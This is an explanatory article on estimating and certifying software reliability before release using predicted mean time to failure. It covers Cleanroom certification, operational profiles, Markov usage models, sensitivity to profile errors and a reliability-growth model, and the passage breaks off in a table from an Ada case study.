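# Certifying software reliability before release from predicted mean time to failure

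## What a mean time to failure says about software

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failing for a given time in a given environment. An engineer can estimate it before release by running the program on inputs like those its users will supply, recording when it fails, and calculating from that record how long it will probably run before it fails again. The estimate is usually a *mean time to failure* (MTTF), which is the expected running time or number of uses until the next failure.

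The proposal to certify software at release with such a figure came from IBM's Federal Systems Division in the early 1980s, as part of a development method called Cleanroom. Dyer and Mills (1981) outlined it at a NASA workshop in *Cleanroom Software Development*. They complained that developers who choose their own test cases end up with evidence that is "entirely anecdotal rather than statistical", and proposed selecting test cases at random and certifying a program on the length of its failure-free runs. Currit (1983) presented the statistical model for this at the 1983 workshop in *Cleanroom certification model*, and Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986) published the journal version as *Certifying the reliability of software*.

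The certificate was meant to settle how reliable the delivered program was, using a calculation that seller and buyer had accepted in advance. Currit wrote of taking the gamble out of product releases for both sides. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, compared it to certifying a bank's net worth, where someone first establishes the facts and then does a prescribed calculation. They admitted that no measure of quality is best in an absolute sense, and that choosing mean time to failure was a business judgement.

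### Where the chance comes in

The statistics behind a mean time to failure come from how people use the software, so the software itself need not have statistical properties. Mills and colleagues based everything else on this point, which answers an objection they raised themselves. Unlike a pump, a program does not wear out. If it fails on some input today, it will fail on the same input tomorrow, so it seems to have no failure rate, only a list of inputs on which it is wrong.

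Suppose a payroll program always gets the deduction wrong for anyone who changes tax code in the middle of a month, and gets every other payslip right. Two firms run identical copies of it. At the first, one payslip in 1,000 belongs to such a person, so a payslip picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The second employs many seasonal workers, and the share there is one in 50, so the chance is 2%.

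In the vocabulary of software reliability, the defect in the deduction code is a *fault* (many older papers use "error"). Each wrong payslip is a *failure*, an occasion when the running software does not do what its specification requires. Producing one payslip is one *demand*, a single use of the software. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs, or sequences of inputs, that the software receives in use, and the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the software fails on one demand drawn at random from that profile. For a program that runs continuously, the more natural quantity is the *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per unit of running time.

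Engineers choose a reliability measure to suit the software's job. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives two examples. The software that shuts down the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear station in England acts only when called on, and it was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. Flight control software in an airliner works continuously, and its requirement might be 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Littlewood also points out that when people speak loosely of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, since the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

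Littlewood blames some of the confusion on reliability engineers' habit of calling hardware failures "random" and software failures "systematic". "Systematic" correctly describes how a software fault turns into a failure. But the user cares about when the next triggering input will arrive, which is uncertain for both hardware and software.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute this in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They grant that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the chance of success stays the same from one run to the next. Most programs keep some memory of earlier runs. A program might add one to a 16-bit counter at every use. After 65,535 correct runs, the next run would wrap the counter round to zero and be certain to fail. Or a program might mishandle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure,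 then failed on 29 February 2020. Standards bodies also disagree with one another. RTCA's standard for airborne software, DO-178C, does not let developers derive a failure rate from how rigorously they built a program, and gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, whereas the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing.

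In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) defend the statistical view by separating "deterministic" from "predictable". A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program, but in practice nobody can tell what number it will produce next without running it. They argue that the mathematics of uncertainty applies wherever the course of an execution is uncertain. This seems to refute the claim that deterministic software cannot have a probability of failure, but it does not answer the complaint about the counter, which is that the probability may change as the program runs.

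The work of Mills and colleagues supports a better reply to that complaint, because they assign probabilities to whole histories of use, including starting conditions. Suppose a tester counts a complete session, from switching on to switching off, as one demand and makes the test sessions as long as real ones. If switching off resets the counter, the counter fault will appear about as often in testing as in use. If no real session reaches 65,536 uses, the fault will appear in neither and do no harm. The date is also an input, and a tester who samples dates over a four-year cycle will draw 29 February on average once in 1,461 draws. The reply fails for a program that users never restart and that testers ran for only a week. It also helps little with the leap day in practice, because every copy in the world would fail on the same morning, and an average over four years hides that.

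### From a failure rate to the chance of a clean run

The arithmetic is simplest when the failure rate is constant, so that a program that has been running for a month is no more and no less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. The rate is then 1/MTTF. Cut a run of length t into n short slices. Each slice carries a chance of failure of about t/(n × MTTF), and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − t/(n × MTTF))ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this approaches

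R(t) = exp(−t/MTTF),

where R(t), the reliability, is the probability of running for a time t without failure.

With separate demands the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − pfd)ⁿ, if each is an independent draw from the same profile. The mean follows from a short argument. Let m be the expected number of demands up to and including the first failure. The first demand uses up one; with probability 1 − pfd it succeeds and the wait starts afresh. So m = 1 + (1 − pfd) × m, which gives

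MTTF = 1/pfd, counted in demands.

At the first firm, the pfd is 0.001, so the MTTF is 1,000 payslips. If the program prints 20 payslips an hour, the MTTF is 50 hours and the failure rate is 0.02 per hour. The chance of an eight-hour day without a wrong payslip is exp(−8/50), or about 85%. At the second firm, the MTTF is 50 payslips, or two and a half hours at the same rate, and the chance of a day without a wrong payslip falls to 4%.

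A system with a constant failure rate has only a 37% chance of running as long as its MTTF, since the formula gives exp(−1) at t = MTTF. Half of all runs end by 69% of the MTTF, because a minority of very long runs raises the average. A buyer who wants a 99% chance of eight hours without a failure needs an MTTF of about 800 hours, a hundred times as long.

Very large values can also mislead if readers take them as the lifetime of a single machine. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to an MTTF of about 114,000 years, and nobody expects a flight computer to last that long. The number makes sense when applied to a fleet. With an MTTF of 10,000 hours, 500 installations that each run 2,000 hours a year will produce about 100 failures a year in total. Mills and colleagues wanted managers to use MTTF this way, multiplying the expected failures by the cost of each, in repairs and in trouble for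 users, and comparing the total with the cost of more testing.

This sum treats hours on different machines as interchangeable. Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance about the second hour. They are right wherever the failure rate is not constant, as with the counter. *Software reliability* reports an experiment with repeated runs on independently generated inputs, in which the times between failures were very nearly exponentially distributed, as they would be with a constant rate. But that pattern would be expected when inputs are independent. The experiment therefore supports the formula under that condition, but leaves open how often real use meets it. Inputs to the payroll program, for example, might well not be independent, because users may change tax codes mostly in April.

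### Why certification counts failures and not faults

The experimenters also found that individual faults differed widely in how often they caused failures. Edward Adams of IBM had shown the same for products on the market in a 1984 paper. His data, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, were design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time a user would wait for a given fault to cause a failure. Littlewood reprints the results for nine products, which look much alike. The figures for the first product are below. The last column is calculated from the other two by dividing each class's share of faults by its waiting time and scaling the results to add up to 100%.

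| Mean time until a given fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

(Nobody waited 5,000 years. With 5,000 machines in the field, a fault of the rarest class turns up somewhere about once a year.)

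With these figures, removing every fault in the top two rows, 63% of the total, would cut the failure rate by 2.4% and raise the MTTF by about a fortieth, too little for any user to notice. Removing only the faults in the bottom two rows, 1.9% of the total, would cut the failure rate by 66% and nearly triple the MTTF. If every fault caused failures equally often, removing half of them would only double it. Mills and colleagues state the same result for IBM's major products in general, where faults cause failures at intervals from 18 months to more than 5,000 years, and removing over 60% of the faults could lower the failure rate by less than 3%. They therefore called counts of faults per thousand lines of code "irrelevant and misleading" as a guide to reliability, and certified the time between failures instead.

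The rarest third of the faults in the table above accounts for less than 1% of the failure rate. Ladkin notes that a third of Adams's faults are too rare for testing to find, but mistakes this share of faults for a share of failures when he concludes that testing can catch the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures.

The rare faults still matter when the reliability target is very strict or when the failures they cause are severe. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running has a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a single such fault would put the program at more than twenty times the flight-control limit of 10⁻⁹. Mills and colleagues distinguish failures that stop the program, failures that spoil every later answer, and sporadic failures after which the program carries on more or less correctly. All three kinds count equally in a plain MTTF, unless the tester keeps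 a separate tally for the severe ones.

### An unchanged version and a repaired one

A program under test fails after 100 hours, then after another 200, then after another 600. If nobody changed the code between failures, these are three observations of one program, and its estimated MTTF is their average, 300 hours. But if programmers repaired the fault after each failure, the tester observed three different programs for one interval each, and the company plans to ship a fourth that nobody has run yet. In that case, 300 hours is not an estimate of the MTTF of any of the four programs.

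Littlewood calls the first task steady-state estimation. It requires representative tests and ordinary statistics, much like estimating the life of physical components from a sample. The second task, which he calls reliability growth, is to predict the MTTF of a newly repaired version from the failures of earlier versions. This requires an extra assumption about the effect of repairs. Adams's data give some reason to expect improvement, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, and early repairs therefore remove a large part of the failure rate. The assessor still has to trust that the trend will continue and that the last repair did not make things worse.

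Advocates and critics of software statistics largely agree that repairing a program's known faults does not guarantee that it will be reliable. Mills and colleagues write that every correction creates a new product, close to the old one but with a different reliability, "intended to be better, but possibly worse". Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that ran for 10,000 hours, failed ten times and had ten repairs. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect only the first to run for another 10,000 hours without failing.

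Littlewood adds that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that one cannot tell from the record before the repair whether this one was bad. He therefore describes a conservative approach for safety-critical software, which is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last change. This turns the second task back into the first, but it ignores everything the team learned while debugging. Many projects plan little or no testing of the finished version, so they are tempted to rely on the growth prediction instead.

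## Drawing tests from the inputs expected in use

Whether engineers test one fixed version or a series of repaired ones, they can predict failures in use from test failures only if the test cases come in roughly the same proportions as the inputs users will supply. These proportions are called the operational profile, and somebody has to write them down before testing starts. This may just mean counting last year's payslips for a payroll program that already has customers, but it takes a good deal of guessing for a product that nobody has used yet.

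### From customers to operations

Musa (1993), then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out a systematic way to draw tests from the inputs expected in use in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. His *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (1999) illustrates it with Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T project. Subscribers phone in a schedule of the numbers where they can be reached, and the system forwards their voice calls and faxes to those numbers. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if they have one, and then to voice mail.

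Engineers begin by listing whoever or whatever can start an operation. For Fone Follower, according to *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), this means the users (whom the engineers find by going through the types of customer), external systems such as the telephone network, and the system itself. They then list the operations that each of these can start, estimate how often each operation happens, and divide by the total. Musa's result was this:

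| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 |
| Entering phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Auditing the phone number database | 0.009 |
| Adding a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Deleting a subscriber | 0.0005 |
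| Recovering from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

(These add up to 1.000001. Malaiya (2020), in *Software Reliability Growth*, reuses the example in his lectures and lowers the figure for deleting a subscriber to 0.000499.)

Musa accordingly gave 15% of the test cases to fax calls. Voice calls make up 74% of the total, and Malaiya explains that splitting them into five types gives better resolution. The split is worthwhile if some types might fail more often than others.

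It is easier to estimate how many times a user performs each operation in a session than to estimate the operation's probability directly. RIT's *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of course slides, lists a word processor user's operations in one session: 1,000 insertions of text, 1,000 spelling checks, 100 repaginations, 25 saves, six cut-and-pastes, and one opening and one closing of a file. That makes 2,133 operations, so the probability that an operation is a save is about 1.2%. The user has five sessions a day and upgrades the software once in six months, so the probability of an upgrade is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

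According to the same slides, profiles are often "best guesses", especially for new products. Musa seems to have accepted this. He ranked organisations on a five-level scale by how fully they practise reliability engineering. Only those at the top level take their profiles from field data, while those at the next three levels down estimate them.

Starting the procedure from customers matters because the same program can be more reliable for some than for others. Suppose the seller of the faulty payroll program expects 80% of all payslips to come from firms with steady staff, where the MTTF is 1,000 payslips, and 20% from seasonal employers, where it is 50. Over all customers, the pfd is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048, and the MTTF is about 208 payslips. The seller can use that MTTF to plan repairs, but no customer will experience it, so a seller who wants to promise each buyer a level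 of reliability needs a separate profile for each type of customer.

### Test cases as walks through states of use

A list of operations with probabilities leaves out their order, and what a user does next usually depends on what is on the screen. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, point out that the probability of an input can change with the mode the software is in, so testers need a separate distribution for each mode. They propose modeling use as a Markov chain, a set of states where the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. A test case is then a random walk from starting the program to leaving it.

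Kouchakdjian, Hevner and colleagues (1993), in *Cleanroom Engineering Handbook*, build such a model for a five-line menu whose last line exits the program. The user starts the program with or without a project file, moves a highlight bar up and down, and presses Enter. Three of the lines do nothing unless a project is open. A state of use therefore consists of the current screen, the highlighted line and whether a project is open. The model has 17 states, including "not started" and "ended".

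Kouchakdjian and colleagues prefer to estimate each arrow's probability from records of real sessions with an earlier version or a prototype, by counting how often users took that arrow. Without records, engineers can imagine themselves as sensible users and write down plausible sessions. If they know nothing about how the software will be used, they can make all the arrows out of a state equally likely.

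For the menu, they wrote down eight sessions, six that start with a valid project file and two that start without one. Every arrow gets a starting count of one, so that none has a probability of zero. The probability of starting with a valid file is therefore (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 7/10. When the top line is highlighted and a project is open, the user moves down in four of the six sessions, moves up in two and presses Enter in none, which gives probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

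A test generator can now produce as many sessions as the testers want. In one possible session, the user starts with a file, presses the up key once (which takes the bar round to the exit line) and presses Enter. The probability of this session is 7/10 × 3/9 × 3/6, or about 12%. If the arrows were equally likely, it would be less than 6%.

The engineers can also calculate the expected length and number of test sessions before running any. With the probabilities from the eight sessions, Kouchakdjian and colleagues get an average session of 21.7 inputs and expect to need about 17 sessions to traverse each arrow. With equally likely arrows, they get an average of 25.9 inputs and expect to need about nine sessions. The choice of probabilities also greatly changes how often the walk visits some states. It visits the project manager screen with a project already open once in about 160 steps with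 the probabilities from the eight sessions, and once in 30 with equally likely arrows. If the program failed on every visit to that state, testers using equally likely arrows would report an MTTF about a fifth as long for the same program and fault.

The method is unwieldy for large systems because each additional yes-or-no attribute can double the number of states, and 20 of them can multiply it by about a million. *Usage Modelling* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1992) handles this with a hierarchical model, which nests small chains inside larger ones.

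### What a forecast takes for granted

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that IEC 61508 attaches to claims based on tests without failures. The tests must have the same distribution as demands in operation, the runs must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and the testers must have an adequate way of detecting failures. There must also be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. Much the same conditions as the first three apply to any forecast from test results.

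The profile must match actual use for the predicted MTTF to be accurate. If 30% of the calls to Fone Follower's subscribers are faxes, instead of the 15% assumed in the profile, failures on fax calls will happen twice as often as forecast. Whether the predicted overall MTTF is then too long or too short depends on whether fax calls fail more or less often than the calls they displace. Testers of nuclear protection systems can come close to an accurate profile because, as Bishop notes in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a plant's safety analysis already quantifies how often each kind of incident will call on the system, and they can use the same mix. Testers of software that takes photographs as input have no such list to start from.

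The usage profile also has to stay accurate. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, expects usage to change as suppliers add services or users change their behaviour. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, presents field data for a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests this may be when field trials gave way to full operation. If so, a forecast made during the trials would have been too optimistic, even though it correctly described the trials.

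The software's internal state in testing must resemble its state in use, or the forecast will omit failures that need a long history, like that of the 16-bit counter. A reactor protection system avoids this difficulty because operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so every demand finds it in the same initial state. (The reset also helps to make successive tests independent.)

Finally, the *oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct, has to catch every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this relatively easy for reactor protection, since each simulated incident should end in a shutdown. It is harder for payslips, where the oracle has to calculate the correct deduction. If an oracle detects only three in four failures, a program with a true MTTF of 750 demands will appear to have one of 1,000. That error is modest, but the calculation assumes that the oracle is equally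 likely to miss any failure. If the testers compare each payslip with the output of the previous version, and both versions contain the tax code fault, they will never see that failure, however many tests they run.

### Why small classes of input can dominate

The effect of the profile on the forecast follows from a short formula. Divide the inputs into classes so that every input belongs to exactly one of them. Let pᵢ be the probability that a demand comes from class i, and qᵢ the probability that the program fails on an input drawn from that class. The chance that the next demand comes from class i and also fails is pᵢ × qᵢ. Because the classes do not overlap, these chances add up:

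pfd = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ.

Suppose class A accounts for 99% of use and fails once in 100,000 demands, while class B accounts for 1% and fails once in 100. Then

pfd = 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻² = 0.0001099,

and the MTTF is about 9,100 demands. Class B causes 91% of the failures. If B is really 5% of use, the pfd rises to 0.0005095 and the MTTF falls to about 1,960 demands. If B is only 0.1% of use, the MTTF is about 50,000. The program is the same in all three cases.

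Moving a share d of use from input class A to class B changes the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by d × (q_B − q_A), where q_A and q_B are the probabilities of failure within each class. An error in the usage profile therefore does no harm if the classes fail equally often, but does a lot of harm if a small class fails much more often than the rest. Testers cannot tell in advance which case applies, because estimating q_B takes many tests of class B, and a class they believe to be rare gets few.

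The formula also covers only the input classes that somebody thought to list, so an input outside them has no term in the sum.

### How far a wrong profile distorts the estimate

Measuring the distortion requires knowing the program's true reliability under each profile, which usually means working with faults known in advance. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a system with known faults to compare the estimates of several reliability growth models with the measured reliability. Another approach is to simulate the programs. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* used random flow graphs to represent programs, introduced errors into the profile and computed estimates from four growth models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error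 in the profile. The two-class example suggests a similar result for MTTF, because the pfd rises linearly with the share of class B but its reciprocal does not change linearly.

Bishop (2002) counted how often each segment of code ran in TRIPV, a real program that calculates a reactor's power from several sensor inputs and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it for 10,000 cycles with each of three kinds of random input: spread evenly over the range, concentrated in the middle, or concentrated at the extremes. With inputs concentrated in the middle, 6 of the 140 segments that could run never did, because much of the program's logic checks for values near the ends of the range.

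He combined these counts with an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a fault makes the program fail with probability λ per test. The chance that the fault survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This chance is small if λ is large, because testers will almost certainly have found the fault already, or if λ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is largest at λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is still below 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has a failure probability of at most N/(eT) after T tests, provided that testers notice and correctly fix each fault at its first failure.

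That limit holds as long as the profile does not change. If it does, Bishop assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. He multiplies the limit by

S = sum over all segments of (share of the program's length) × (runs per demand in use)/(runs per demand in testing).

A segment that ran in 1% of tests but runs in 50% of uses has a ratio of 50. In his small example that segment is a third of the program, and the limit on the failure rate goes up 17-fold. For TRIPV he calculated these values of S from the counts:

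| Inputs in testing | Even in use | Extreme in use | Central in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Central | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 |

The direction of the change from test inputs to inputs in use matters more than its size. A team that tests with evenly spread inputs and meets central ones in use is slightly better off than it expected, because the central inputs run well-tested code. A team that tests with central inputs and meets evenly spread ones has to raise its limit more than a hundredfold.

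Bishop checked these factors against 12 known faults in TRIPV. He activated one fault at a time, measured its failure rate under each kind of input, and calculated how the program would have behaved if testers had found and fixed the faults in turn. Switching from central to even inputs raised the failure probability by orders of magnitude, but the probability stayed within the rescaled limit. The effects were much smaller in PREPRO, a European Space Agency program that reads antenna descriptions and has 28 known faults. The factor was 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other.

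The factor of 346 is probably not typical of real changes in use, since Bishop chose very different, artificial distributions. He also admits that his method misses cases where inputs become more likely to cause failures without changing which code runs. If the payroll program's deduction code runs once for every payslip, it runs just as often at the seasonal employer as at the steady one, so S is 1 even though failures are 20 times as frequent. I would therefore not take a low S alone as reassurance.

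Malaiya tells his students that an accurate profile may not be needed. The TRIPV figures suggest that this is roughly true for a team that has tested evenly, but badly wrong for one that has tested mostly the middle of the range. *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (Weyns and Runeson, 2007) gives a quick way to calculate how uncertainty about usage affects the predicted reliability of systems modelled as Markov chains.

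### Adjusting old results to a new profile

A team that recorded its test results by class can reuse them when the profile changes. If 10 of 1,000 tests in class B failed, the team's estimate of q_B is 0.01, and it can use this in the weighted sum with its new estimate of p_B. This works as long as the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. If fax calls used to be one page long and are now mostly 50 pages, the old failure probability for fax calls may no longer apply.

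If no test failed, every estimated qᵢ is zero and the calculation gives nothing useful. In that case, Bishop and Povyakalo look for the worst pfd that the results still allow. With a single class, they take the largest value of q for which N successes in a row would have a probability of at least α. This is approximately ln(1/α)/N, or 3/N for 95% confidence (α = 0.05), so 3,000 successful tests support a pfd of about 0.001.

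With several classes and nᵢ successful tests in each, the chance of seeing no failure is approximately exp(−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)). For that to be at least 0.05, the sum n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … can be at most 3. One can think of the 3 as a budget that a pessimist may spend on suspecting the different classes. Raising qᵢ by a small amount costs nᵢ times that amount and adds pᵢ times that amount to the pfd. The pessimist gets most for the money by spending all of it on the class with the highest ratio of pᵢ to nᵢ, which gives

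upper bound on pfd = (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

In their example, five classes received 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests, in proportion to the expected profile, and none failed, which gives a bound of 0.001 on the failure probability. If the third class, which the testers expected to be 0.2% of use, is really 10.2%, and the fifth class is correspondingly smaller, the formula gives a bound of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, about 40 times the original bound. The increase is so large because six successful tests cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure probability of 39% in the third class, which now supplies a tenth of all demands.

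Bishop and Povyakalo also express the loss as a number of tests. To match the new profile, the team would have to throw away results from the other classes until the six tests made up 10.2% of what remained. That would leave about 59 relevant tests out of 3,000.

An older formula by Ehrenberger for the same problem is too optimistic here. It averages the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by the new profile, but the worst case requires the largest ratio. Bishop and Povyakalo report its result as 0.0021. The formula as they print it gives about 0.006, which is still far below the true bound of 0.040.

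Testers can limit this effect by adding tests to the thin classes before the profile changes. With 300 extra tests in the third class, a shift of up to ten percentage points towards any one class raises the bound by a factor of at most 2.3, and the largest increase comes from a shift towards the class with 234 tests. With 300 extra tests in every class, which increases the total by half, the original bound holds after any such shift. The extra tests protect the claim against errors in the expected profile but do not strengthen it if that profile is correct. A small number of extra tests can be enough when the rare classes are unlikely to grow much. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that five tests for each of 50 very rare classes would add at most 250 to the 4,600 that a team needs for 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.001.

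### Rare operations with serious consequences

Tests drawn in proportion to use seldom exercise operations that are rare but critical. In 10,000 random tests of Fone Follower, there is only a 1% chance that recovery from a hardware failure will come up at all. Malaiya says rare and special cases are the main cause of failures in highly reliable systems. To find faults in such systems, he recommends spreading tests evenly over the input space. He reserves the operational profile for quick, limited testing and for deciding whether to accept the product.

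The usual remedy is to test rare operations more often than users will need them and correct for this in the calculation. Take classes A and B again, with B at 1% of use. If a team draws 10,000 tests from the profile, it will run about 100 in class B and see perhaps one failure, too few for a useful estimate. If it runs 5,000 tests in each class, it will see about 50 failures in class B. Dividing the 10,000 tests by these 50 failures would give an MTTF of 200 demands, which is much too short. Weighting class B's failure probability of 0.01 by its 1% share of use gives the correct contribution of 0.0001 to the pfd.

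Running fewer tests of class A weakens the evidence about it. After 5,000 tests without a failure, A's failure probability could still be as high as 0.0006 at 95% confidence. Since A is nearly all of use, that uncertainty outweighs what the team has learned about B. The team would do better to keep the 9,900 tests of A and add more tests of B.

Bishop also considered distributing tests according to how much code each branch leads to, rather than according to expected use. If one side of a branch leads to 30 lines and the other to 140, testers would send 3/17 of the cases to the first side and 14/17 to the second. For simple branching programs, this makes S equal to 1 whatever the users do. Loops, shared subroutines and conditions that depend on one another generally make this impossible in real programs, and Bishop did not think the method could replace realistic testing. He recommended adding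 tests for the code that runs least and monitoring which code runs in operation so that the team can adjust its claim.

A critical operation that is rarely used has little effect on the MTTF, even when the MTTF is correctly weighted. Suppose a team runs 1,000 extra tests of Fone Follower's hardware recovery and 100 of them fail. Recovery has a probability of one in a million, so these failures add only 10⁻⁷ to the pfd. Yet one recovery in ten would leave the system down, possibly for every subscriber at once, so the team has to report the 10% failure rate separately. Musa allowed for such operations by considering criticality alongside the profile when he allocated test cases and test time. The extra tests also have to resemble the real event. A tester who simulates a hardware failure by switching off a processor learns little about recovery from a faulty processor that keeps running and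 corrupts the subscriber database.

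## The Cleanroom model: predicting MTTF from one repaired version to the next

Upper bounds from tests without failures apply to a program that nobody changes. Cleanroom's inventors also wanted to forecast the MTTF of a program being repaired during testing, so they fitted a curve to the failure times of successive versions. The idea goes back at least to an unpublished report by Mills (1980), *A Certified MTBF for Clean Room Software Development* (MTBF is the mean time between failures). The formulas in the 1986 paper by Currit and colleagues are best read with Curritt, Dyer and Mills (1989), a one-page correction of typographical errors and misinterpretations.

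### Programmers who never run their program

Programmers in a Cleanroom project check their software by reading it, without running it. Linger (1993), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, describes the method. Beside each piece of code, the programmers write what it is meant to do, and the team then meets to decide whether the code does it. A sequence of statements needs one check, that the steps together produce the stated result. An if-then-else needs two, one for each branch. A loop needs three: that it always ends, that one pass followed by the rest of the loop gives the stated result, and that doing nothing gives that result when the loop has no work to do. Linger's example, a short procedure that moves the odd numbers in a queue ahead of the even ones, needs 15 checks. Every member of the team has to agree on every check.

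The team delivers the software in increments, each of which adds functions to a program that users could already operate. Mills and colleagues give 5,000 to 15,000 lines as the typical size of an increment. A separate certification team then runs the program for the first time, on test cases drawn from the operational profile. These testers know how people will use the program but not how it works inside. They record the time or number of uses between failures and report each failure to the programmers, who make a new version with the repair. If the program fails too often, the testers send the whole increment back for rework.

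The ban on private debugging also means that a Cleanroom record starts with the first execution, so it includes the short early intervals on which the curve depends. In an ordinary project, programmers remove the most troublesome faults at their own desks before anyone keeps a record.

### A constant ratio between versions

Currit derived the curve in a paper in NASA's *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1983). Suppose the first version has an MTTF of A. The first fault that the programmers repair caused a share p₁ of its failures, the second a share p₂, and so on. After k repairs, the program fails only 1 − p₁ − … − pₖ times as often as at the start, so

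MTTFₖ = A/(1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − pₖ).

Currit then assumed that each share is a fixed fraction a of the one before, so that pᵢ = (1 − a) × aⁱ⁻¹. The part of the failure rate that remains after k repairs is then aᵏ, and

MTTFₖ = A × Bᵏ, where B = 1/a.

If a is one half, the first repair removes half of the failure rate, the next removes half of what is left, and the MTTF doubles each time. A program that starts with an MTTF of 5 uses reaches 160 after five repairs. Adams's data make it plausible that each repair removes a smaller share of the original failure rate than the one before, since the most frequent faults tend to show up first. The formula can also cover a repair that removes one fault and adds a smaller one, with pᵢ standing for the net reduction in the failure rate.

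The testers do not know the MTTF of any version, only how long it ran before it failed. Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993), in *Planning and Certifying Software*, explain how to estimate A and B from these runs. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line,

log MTTFₖ = log A + k × log B.

The testers plot the logarithm of each observed run against the version number, fit a line by least squares, and extend it to the version they are about to release.

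The result needs a correction for bias. A program with a constant failure rate has many runs much shorter than its MTTF, and these greatly lower the average of the logarithms. The natural logarithm of a run's length is on average 0.577 less than that of the MTTF, so the fitted line gives about 56% of the true MTTF. Converting the extended line back from logarithms raises the estimate on average, because equal errors in the logarithm produce larger overestimates than underestimates. Poore and colleagues assume that the runs are exponentially distributed, calculate the net bias, and remove it. They consider this simpler and more accurate than the more common method, maximum likelihood, which picks the values of A and B that make the observed runs most probable.

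The curve can save a lot of testing. If versions 0 to n − 1 each run for exactly their MTTF, the testers run A × (Bⁿ − 1)/(B − 1) cases in all, and the predicted MTTF of version n is roughly B − 1 times that total. With B = 2, a thousand test cases give a predicted MTTF of about a thousand uses. If the testers instead test one version and accept it only if it never fails, a thousand cases support an MTTF of only about 430 at 90% confidence. But the curve's advantage depends on fast improvement. With B = 1.1, a thousand cases give a predicted MTTF of only about 100, so the testers would do better to test a single version.

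### Thirty-six failures in an Ada program

Poore and colleagues apply the model to a real project, an Ada program of about 24,000 lines. Half the code was new and half came from a library. The team built the program in four increments, and the testers ran 989 test cases and saw 36 failures. Twenty came from errors in logic and file handling, seven from the reused library, six from the team's inexperience with Ada and three from the Ada compiler. Poore and colleagues count all 36, reasoning that a customer does not care who made the mistake.

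The testers stopped when the model predicted that the finished program would handle a single use correctly with probability 0.9978, which corresponds to an MTTF of about 473 uses. The table below covers the fourth and last increment, the complete program. The final column shows the model's prediction for each version, based on the versions before it.

| Version | Average uses between failures | Model's forecast for this version |
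|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 38.5 | – |
| 3 | 28 | 47 |
| 4 | 12 | 122 |
| 5 | 29 | 81 |
| 6 | 87 | 106 |
| 7 | 200 (see below) | 216 |
| Next | – | 473 |

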